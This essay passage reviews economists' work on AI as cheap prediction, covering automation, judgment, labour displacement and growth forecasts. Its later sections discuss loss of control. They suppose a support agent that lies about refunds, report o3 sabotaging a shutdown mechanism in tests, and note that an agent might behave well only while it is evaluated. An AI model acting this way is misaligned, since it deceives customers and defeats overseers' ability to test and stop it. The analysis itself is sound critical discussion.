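A small change in the gap between the system's judgment and the worker's can decide whether the company keeps the worker. For example, a worker might spot an opportunity 80 per cent of the time, with the value of each later round discounted by a factor of 0.9. With a tool, each improvement brings 10 in benefits and takes 3 in effort, for a total value of 20. An automated system succeeds just as often and costs almost nothing to run. If it has 90 per cent of the worker's ability in both kinds of judgment, it is worth 18.4 and the company keeps the worker. At 95 per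 cent, it is worth 22.8 and the company replaces the worker.

Agrawal and colleagues use this model to derive what they call the paradox of tool improvement. Better tools make the people who use them more productive, so full automation becomes less attractive. But that holds only if the automated system does not improve as well. Catalini and colleagues object that the flexibility gap is a "retreating frontier" and should not be treated as fixed. That seems right for AI, because the same new model can often either assist a person or run an automated system.

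### Evidence that judgment becomes more valuable

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, argued that the distribution of judgment would increasingly determine the distribution of wealth and power. They originally relied on a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81 per cent because those scientists were better at picking out promising suggestions. MIT has said it has no confidence in the research, and the magazine removed the study from the article two weeks after publication.

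In the corrected version, Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment on university debating by Roldán-Monés. AI made the stronger debaters 12 per cent more likely to win and did little for the weaker ones. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the stronger debaters' gains in credibility, rhetoric and rebuttal as gains from judgment. This use of "judgment" is much broader than working out payoffs, so the experiment only weakly supports their theory. They also concede in the article that more sophisticated AI "may redefine which forms of judgment remain scarce".

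### Can people tell an AI what they want?

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people can pass their preferences to an AI. They asked 267 US adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write instructions for an AI, Claude Opus 4.5, that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, which the researchers compared with the AI's predictions.

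| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

With just two earlier choices from the harder questions, Claude's predictions were as accurate as with the written instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions itself from a person's 13 choices, its predictions were right 73 per cent of the time. The choices evidently contained information that people had trouble putting into words. This weakens Goldfarb's point about implicit goals, because people's choices may still reveal goals they cannot state.

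The participants were also poor judges of which AI method predicted their decisions better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent let the better one decide for them, which was not statistically different from guessing.

Still, the AI got about a quarter of the choices wrong, even though every prize and probability was on the screen. Some of those errors may have been unavoidable, since people do not always choose the same way twice. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk did about as well, predicting 75 per cent of choices correctly. An AI predicting which software a hospital would choose would have far more to consider and far fewer past decisions to learn from.

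### Judging research before and after the results

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a less routine kind of judgment by asking AI models which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. These researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test used only preferences they were strongly confident in. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts.

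Sixty per cent is only a little better than guessing, and with so few pairs, someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Models have done better when they could learn from results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) used points in long tasks where an agent could go in either of two directions, and labelled the better direction by what happened later. A model trained on these judgments gave advice that raised another agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers to recognise which paper in each pair would attract more citations. The model beat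 leading general models at that task, although citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) also provides some evidence on opportunity judgment. It gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The agents fell well short, mainly in turning a research direction into a concrete approach. They had less trouble finding directions. This counts somewhat against the idea that people will keep their advantage in spotting opportunities, although matching what a field does next is easier than seeing what it has missed.

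When results are easy to measure, many attempts can make up for poor judgment. If an agent tests 50 ideas, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, it has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. A researcher who has time to test only five ideas has a 41 per cent chance, even if each idea is twice as likely to work. But somebody first has to decide what counts as working. That decision is closer to Prat's question about grades, which the university could measure without knowing how much they mattered.

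## Does the framing understate large or catastrophic change?

Some critics think that Agrawal and his coauthors missed AI's largest effects by concentrating on single decisions inside organisations that otherwise stay the same, such as a bank approving a payment or a university admitting a student. AI might change whole industries or leave workers poorer, and an AI system might do things that nobody wants or can stop.

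### Bresnahan's objection and the taxi industry

In their 2019 paper on jobs, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divided work into tasks and asked which ones machines would take over. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that the economist Timothy Bresnahan said to him at a conference that summer that he hated the paper, because meaningful change doesn't happen task by task. Goldfarb credits that conversation with their later work on system-level change, which means redesigning a whole organisation or industry around a technology.

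Agrawal and his co-authors developed the idea in their second book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), and he explained it to the Technology Policy Institute using taxis. A taxi driver benefits from predictions of the fastest route and the best place to look for the next passenger. A taxi company could give both predictions to its existing drivers and change nothing else, which Agrawal calls a point solution. If drivers had a passenger 70 per cent of the time instead of 60, they would carry about a sixth more passengers, but the industry would look much the same.

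Uber redesigned the system instead. London taxi drivers study the city's streets for three years, but a newcomer with a navigation app can find the way immediately, so Uber could recruit untrained drivers. Agrawal said about 200,000 people worked as taxi and limousine drivers before Uber, and between 3 and 4 million now drive for Uber. He didn't say which countries those figures cover, and they count people rather than hours, so they probably exaggerate the growth in rides.

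The idea of system-level change answers much of Bresnahan's objection, but cheap prediction explains only part of Uber's success. Uber also needed smartphones, automatic payment and cities that tolerated it. Someone who knew in 2008 that route prediction was getting cheap could have guessed that drivers' knowledge of routes would lose value, but couldn't have guessed from that alone that an app would reorganise the industry.

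System-level change also makes the outlook for workers more worrying. Agrawal agreed that taxi drivers had been hurt by a service that benefited most people, and he expected society to face similar trade-offs throughout the economy. He did not expect them soon. In 2024 he thought most companies were still adopting point solutions, which might eliminate some jobs but would not transform work.

### Kotlikoff's charge of complacency

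Kotlikoff thought the book was far too relaxed about workers. In his 2019 review, he described its answer to the largest economic questions as a combination of "We don't know" and "What me worry?" The book answered yes to whether there would still be jobs, "perhaps" to whether inequality would grow, and "it depends" to whether a few companies would control everything.

He cited a model he had built with Seth Benzell, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In it, AI improves technology but lowers wages, so workers save less and investment falls. Later generations then have less capital, and output can eventually fall well below what it would have been without AI.

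A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays half in wages. Workers save half their wages for old age, retired people spend everything they have, and the 25 that workers save becomes the next generation's capital. AI then raises output to 110 but cuts the workers' share to a quarter. Workers now earn 27.5 and save 13.75, so the next generation has 45 per cent less capital. If output varies with capital raised to the power of 0.75, the standard assumption when capital earns three quarters of income, that generation produces about 70.

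The result depends heavily on who saves. In the example, the retired owners of capital receive 82.5 and spend it all. If they saved about 14 per cent of it, the capital stock would not shrink. A government could also tax them and invest the money. The model shows that it is possible for better technology to make later generations poorer, but it does not show that this is likely.

Some of Kotlikoff's alarm was premature. He wrote that nobody could safely choose radiology as a profession any more, but in 2026 Goldfarb observed that there were still plenty of radiologists.

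Kotlikoff also wanted more discussion of state control. When he was a 16-year-old exchange student in Germany, his host father told him that parents under the Nazis could not tell their children the truth about the regime, because a child might repeat it at school and the parents could go to prison. Kotlikoff wrote that governments were already using AI to work out what people think, and to decide whether to deny them jobs or lock them up for it.

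The idea of cheap prediction explains well how AI could aid political repression. A secret police force that once needed thousands of informers could buy predictions instead and use its own judgment about whom to punish. But Agrawal models decisions from the decision-maker's point of view, so harm to other people counts only if the decision-maker cares about them.

### Unlimited AI geniuses

By 2025 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb were modelling much larger changes. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written of a future "country of geniuses in a data center". *Genius on Demand* (2025) examines what would happen to knowledge workers if employers could use as many AI geniuses as they liked.

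In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker extrapolates from the known answer, which becomes less reliable as the distance d from it grows. A genius works out the exact answer, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. The value of each worker's answer is:

- Routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero when d is greater than q
- Human genius: 1 − ηd²
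- AI genius: 1 − η_AI d²

q is the distance at which a routine worker's guess becomes useless, while η and η_AI measure how hard original thought is for a person and for an AI. The table uses q = 0.4, η = 1 and η_AI = 3.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

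Human geniuses are scarce, so before AI arrives, managers use them where they add the most. With these numbers, that is at a distance of 0.4, where routine guesses stop being useful. When AI arrives, managers at first leave the routine workers where they are. They move the human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest, and give AI the questions in between. Later, managers reassign every question to the worker or AI that answers it best, and the routine workers lose all their work.

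In the abstract, Agrawal and his coauthors say this may happen if AI's efficiency approaches that of a human genius. The condition they derive is much easier to meet. AI replaces all the routine workers if η_AI is at most 1/q², which is 6.25 in this example. An AI could therefore be only one-sixth as efficient as a human genius at original thought and still replace every routine worker.

That result is hardly complacent, but the model has no wages, so it cannot show what the displaced workers would earn or whether they would find other jobs. Agrawal and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat AI as an independent worker and leave out its use as a tool. The change may be slow in practice. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a warning from Agrawal and Gans that AI's solutions may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production", so companies will have to run experiments to find out what works.

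### When automation makes the remaining work more valuable

Goldfarb's paper on what he calls O-ring automation is more encouraging for workers. The name comes from economist Michael Kremer's theory of production, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's theory, one badly done task can ruin the whole product, so each task is worth more when people do the others well.

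Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that the same can be true of the tasks within one person's job. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the value of the result is the product of their qualities. A worker who spends half the day on each achieves a quality of 0.7 in both, for a value of 0.49. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.9. The worker spends the whole day on the other and also reaches 0.9, so the value rises to 0.81. To take over the second task, a machine would now have to beat 0.9 instead of 0.7.

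Benzell, who co-hosts the podcast, objected that extra time does not always make people better at the work that remains. A doctor who no longer has to diagnose patients may still have a poor bedside manner. Goldfarb replied that hospitals could train a new kind of medical professional for that work. This would help patients, though not the doctor, and it might open good jobs to people with two to four years of training instead of ten.

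Employment also depends on demand. In the example, each worker's output rises by about 65 per cent, so the employer needs as many workers as before only if customers buy about 65 per cent more. Goldfarb accepts this point and says economists do not yet have good data on how strongly the tasks within jobs depend on one another.

The protection also ends if a machine can do the last task better and more cheaply than a person who does only that task. Peter McCluskey (2019), reviewing *Prediction Machines* on his blog Bayesian Investor, compared this possibility to machines replacing horses. He agreed that the framework should work rather well in the near term, but thought that if AI surpassed people at mental work in general, human wages might no longer buy enough food. He complained that the book raised the comparison with horses but mostly dismissed it without a clear reason.

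### Forecasts of ordinary growth

Goldfarb expects AI itself to advance quickly. When Justified Posteriors gave him three scenarios for AI in 2030, he split nearly all the probability equally between the moderate and rapid ones. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical work. Yet he forecast annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) of only 2 to 3 per cent by 2050, and assuming the rapid scenario was certain barely changed his forecast. He expected bottlenecks to hold growth back, but said "we'll find out" when asked which would be the biggest.

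The scenarios come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey in which most economists gave growth forecasts close to Goldfarb's. The median forecast was 2.5 per cent. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance and expected growth of 3.5 per cent if it happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the faster rate would make the US economy about 25 per cent larger in 2050.

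The economists expected that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of US wealth in that case.

Their main reasons for expecting modest growth were slow adoption, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a related argument by the economist Ben Jones that even with unlimited intelligence, scientists would have to wait for physical experiments and regulators. For example, a new medicine that needs four years of analysis and six years of trials and approval would still take six years if AI reduced the analysis time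 to zero.

Research on AI itself may face fewer of these delays, because much of it happens on computers. AI could improve very quickly while national productivity barely changed. Small productivity gains today are therefore weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in ten years. Fast progress inside AI companies also gives little reason to expect the whole economy to grow faster soon. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than of how fast AI would progress.

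GDP may also be a poor measure of how much has changed. Goldfarb pointed out that if robots made medicine very cheap, medicine could shrink as a share of GDP, as farming has, even while people lived much longer. A median forecast can also fail to reflect the chance of a disaster. An economist who saw a 10 per cent chance of collapse, and otherwise expected growth of around 2.5 per cent, would give a median of about 2.5 per cent. Some of the economists did mention war, social collapse or existential risk from AI when they explained their forecasts.

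Agrawal has been more willing than Goldfarb to plan for a break with the past. In July 2026 he helped to organise *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. More than 200 economists signed it, according to Lichtenberg (2026). They warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The charge of complacency about the economy no longer fits Agrawal, whatever one thinks of the 2018 book.

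### Can a prediction machine escape control?

Thinking of AI as a prediction machine can make the idea of losing control of it seem confused. The argument would be that a system that predicts has no goals of its own, and that its predictions have no effect until someone decides how much each outcome matters, which only people can do. It would follow that if AI causes a disaster, the fault lies with a person who chose badly, and the solution is to govern how people use it.

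The claims in this argument come from Agrawal and his coauthors. They claim in the book that only humans provide judgment, and Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute in 2024 that there had been "zero advance in machines having judgment". Goldfarb said on the podcast that people remain responsible for what models do. But neither Agrawal nor Goldfarb offered these remarks as proof that people will stay in control.

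The book treats the subject lightly. Kotlikoff quotes its answer to "Will the world end?", a joke that readers still have time to read the book. McCluskey thought the authors had dismissed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people, without quite understanding its claims. He did not explain what they had misunderstood.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give a reason to doubt that people supply all the goals. They describe agents as optimisers because developers train them to achieve objectives, but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare the problem to an employment contract, since a developer cannot write a reward that covers everything an agent might do, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation.

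For example, a company might reward an AI customer service agent for each complaint it closes. The agent could learn that customers stop writing if it tells them, falsely, that a refund is coming. Its predictions about customers would be accurate, but it would use them to close complaints rather than to satisfy customers, and more accurate predictions would help it deceive them.

Hadfield and Koh also cite cases in which models did things nobody had asked for. After researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. In safety tests in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. These results do not show that the models had a lasting plan, and Hadfield and Koh say there is too little evidence on whether AI systems have stable preferences. But a model without stable preferences would not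 reliably have the preferences its developers intended either.

People can be responsible for what the agents do without controlling it, just as engineers who build a dam badly are responsible for the flood when it breaks but cannot stop the water. A defender of the reassuring argument could reply that people still chose the training methods and decided to use the agents. Those choices are a good reason to hold people responsible, but they don't show that people are in control.

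Economists can also model a catastrophe that does not require hostile machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves unusually fast, buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others, and the fast copiers take over. In every stable outcome, the economy ends up using AI only to make more AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

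### What Agrawal has written about catastrophe

Agrawal has raised the possibility of catastrophe, but mostly as a question for other researchers. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) list safety risks among nine major challenges for economists. They ask how the costs of making AI safe compare with the benefits, and what incentives companies have to make it safe. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that, without careful management, the results could include mass unemployment "and even catastrophe". They do not estimate how likely that is.

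Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek go a little further in the introduction to their 2026 volume, where they summarise a chapter by the economist Chad Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. Jones starts from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of dying should be willing to pay roughly $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance. How much a country should spend also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Jones concludes that the right amount is probably more than 1 per cent of GDP a year, and his baseline estimate is about 16 per cent.

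In the same passage, Agrawal and colleagues mention three ways AI might go catastrophically wrong: a collapse in the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of decision-making power and of markets. All three could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. The list leaves out AI agents that pursue goals nobody intended, though Hadfield and Koh discuss them in another chapter of the volume.

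Agrawal made his most concrete proposal on safety in his 2024 interview with the Technology Policy Institute, where he did not discuss loss of control. He wanted every regulated industry that adopts AI to have an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration. Officials would test each system on many simulated cases and approve it if the benefits far outweighed the harm. He expected clear rules to attract investment and increase the use of AI.

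Such tests would catch many ordinary failures, but drug trials work partly because one patient's bad reaction does not cause another's. Copies of the same AI can fail together. Suppose 1,000 banks use a model that goes wrong in one situation out of a hundred. About ten would have trouble at any one time if each bank faced its own situation, but all 1,000 could have trouble on the same day if the model went wrong in a financial panic. An agent that could recognise a simulation might also behave well until officials had approved it.
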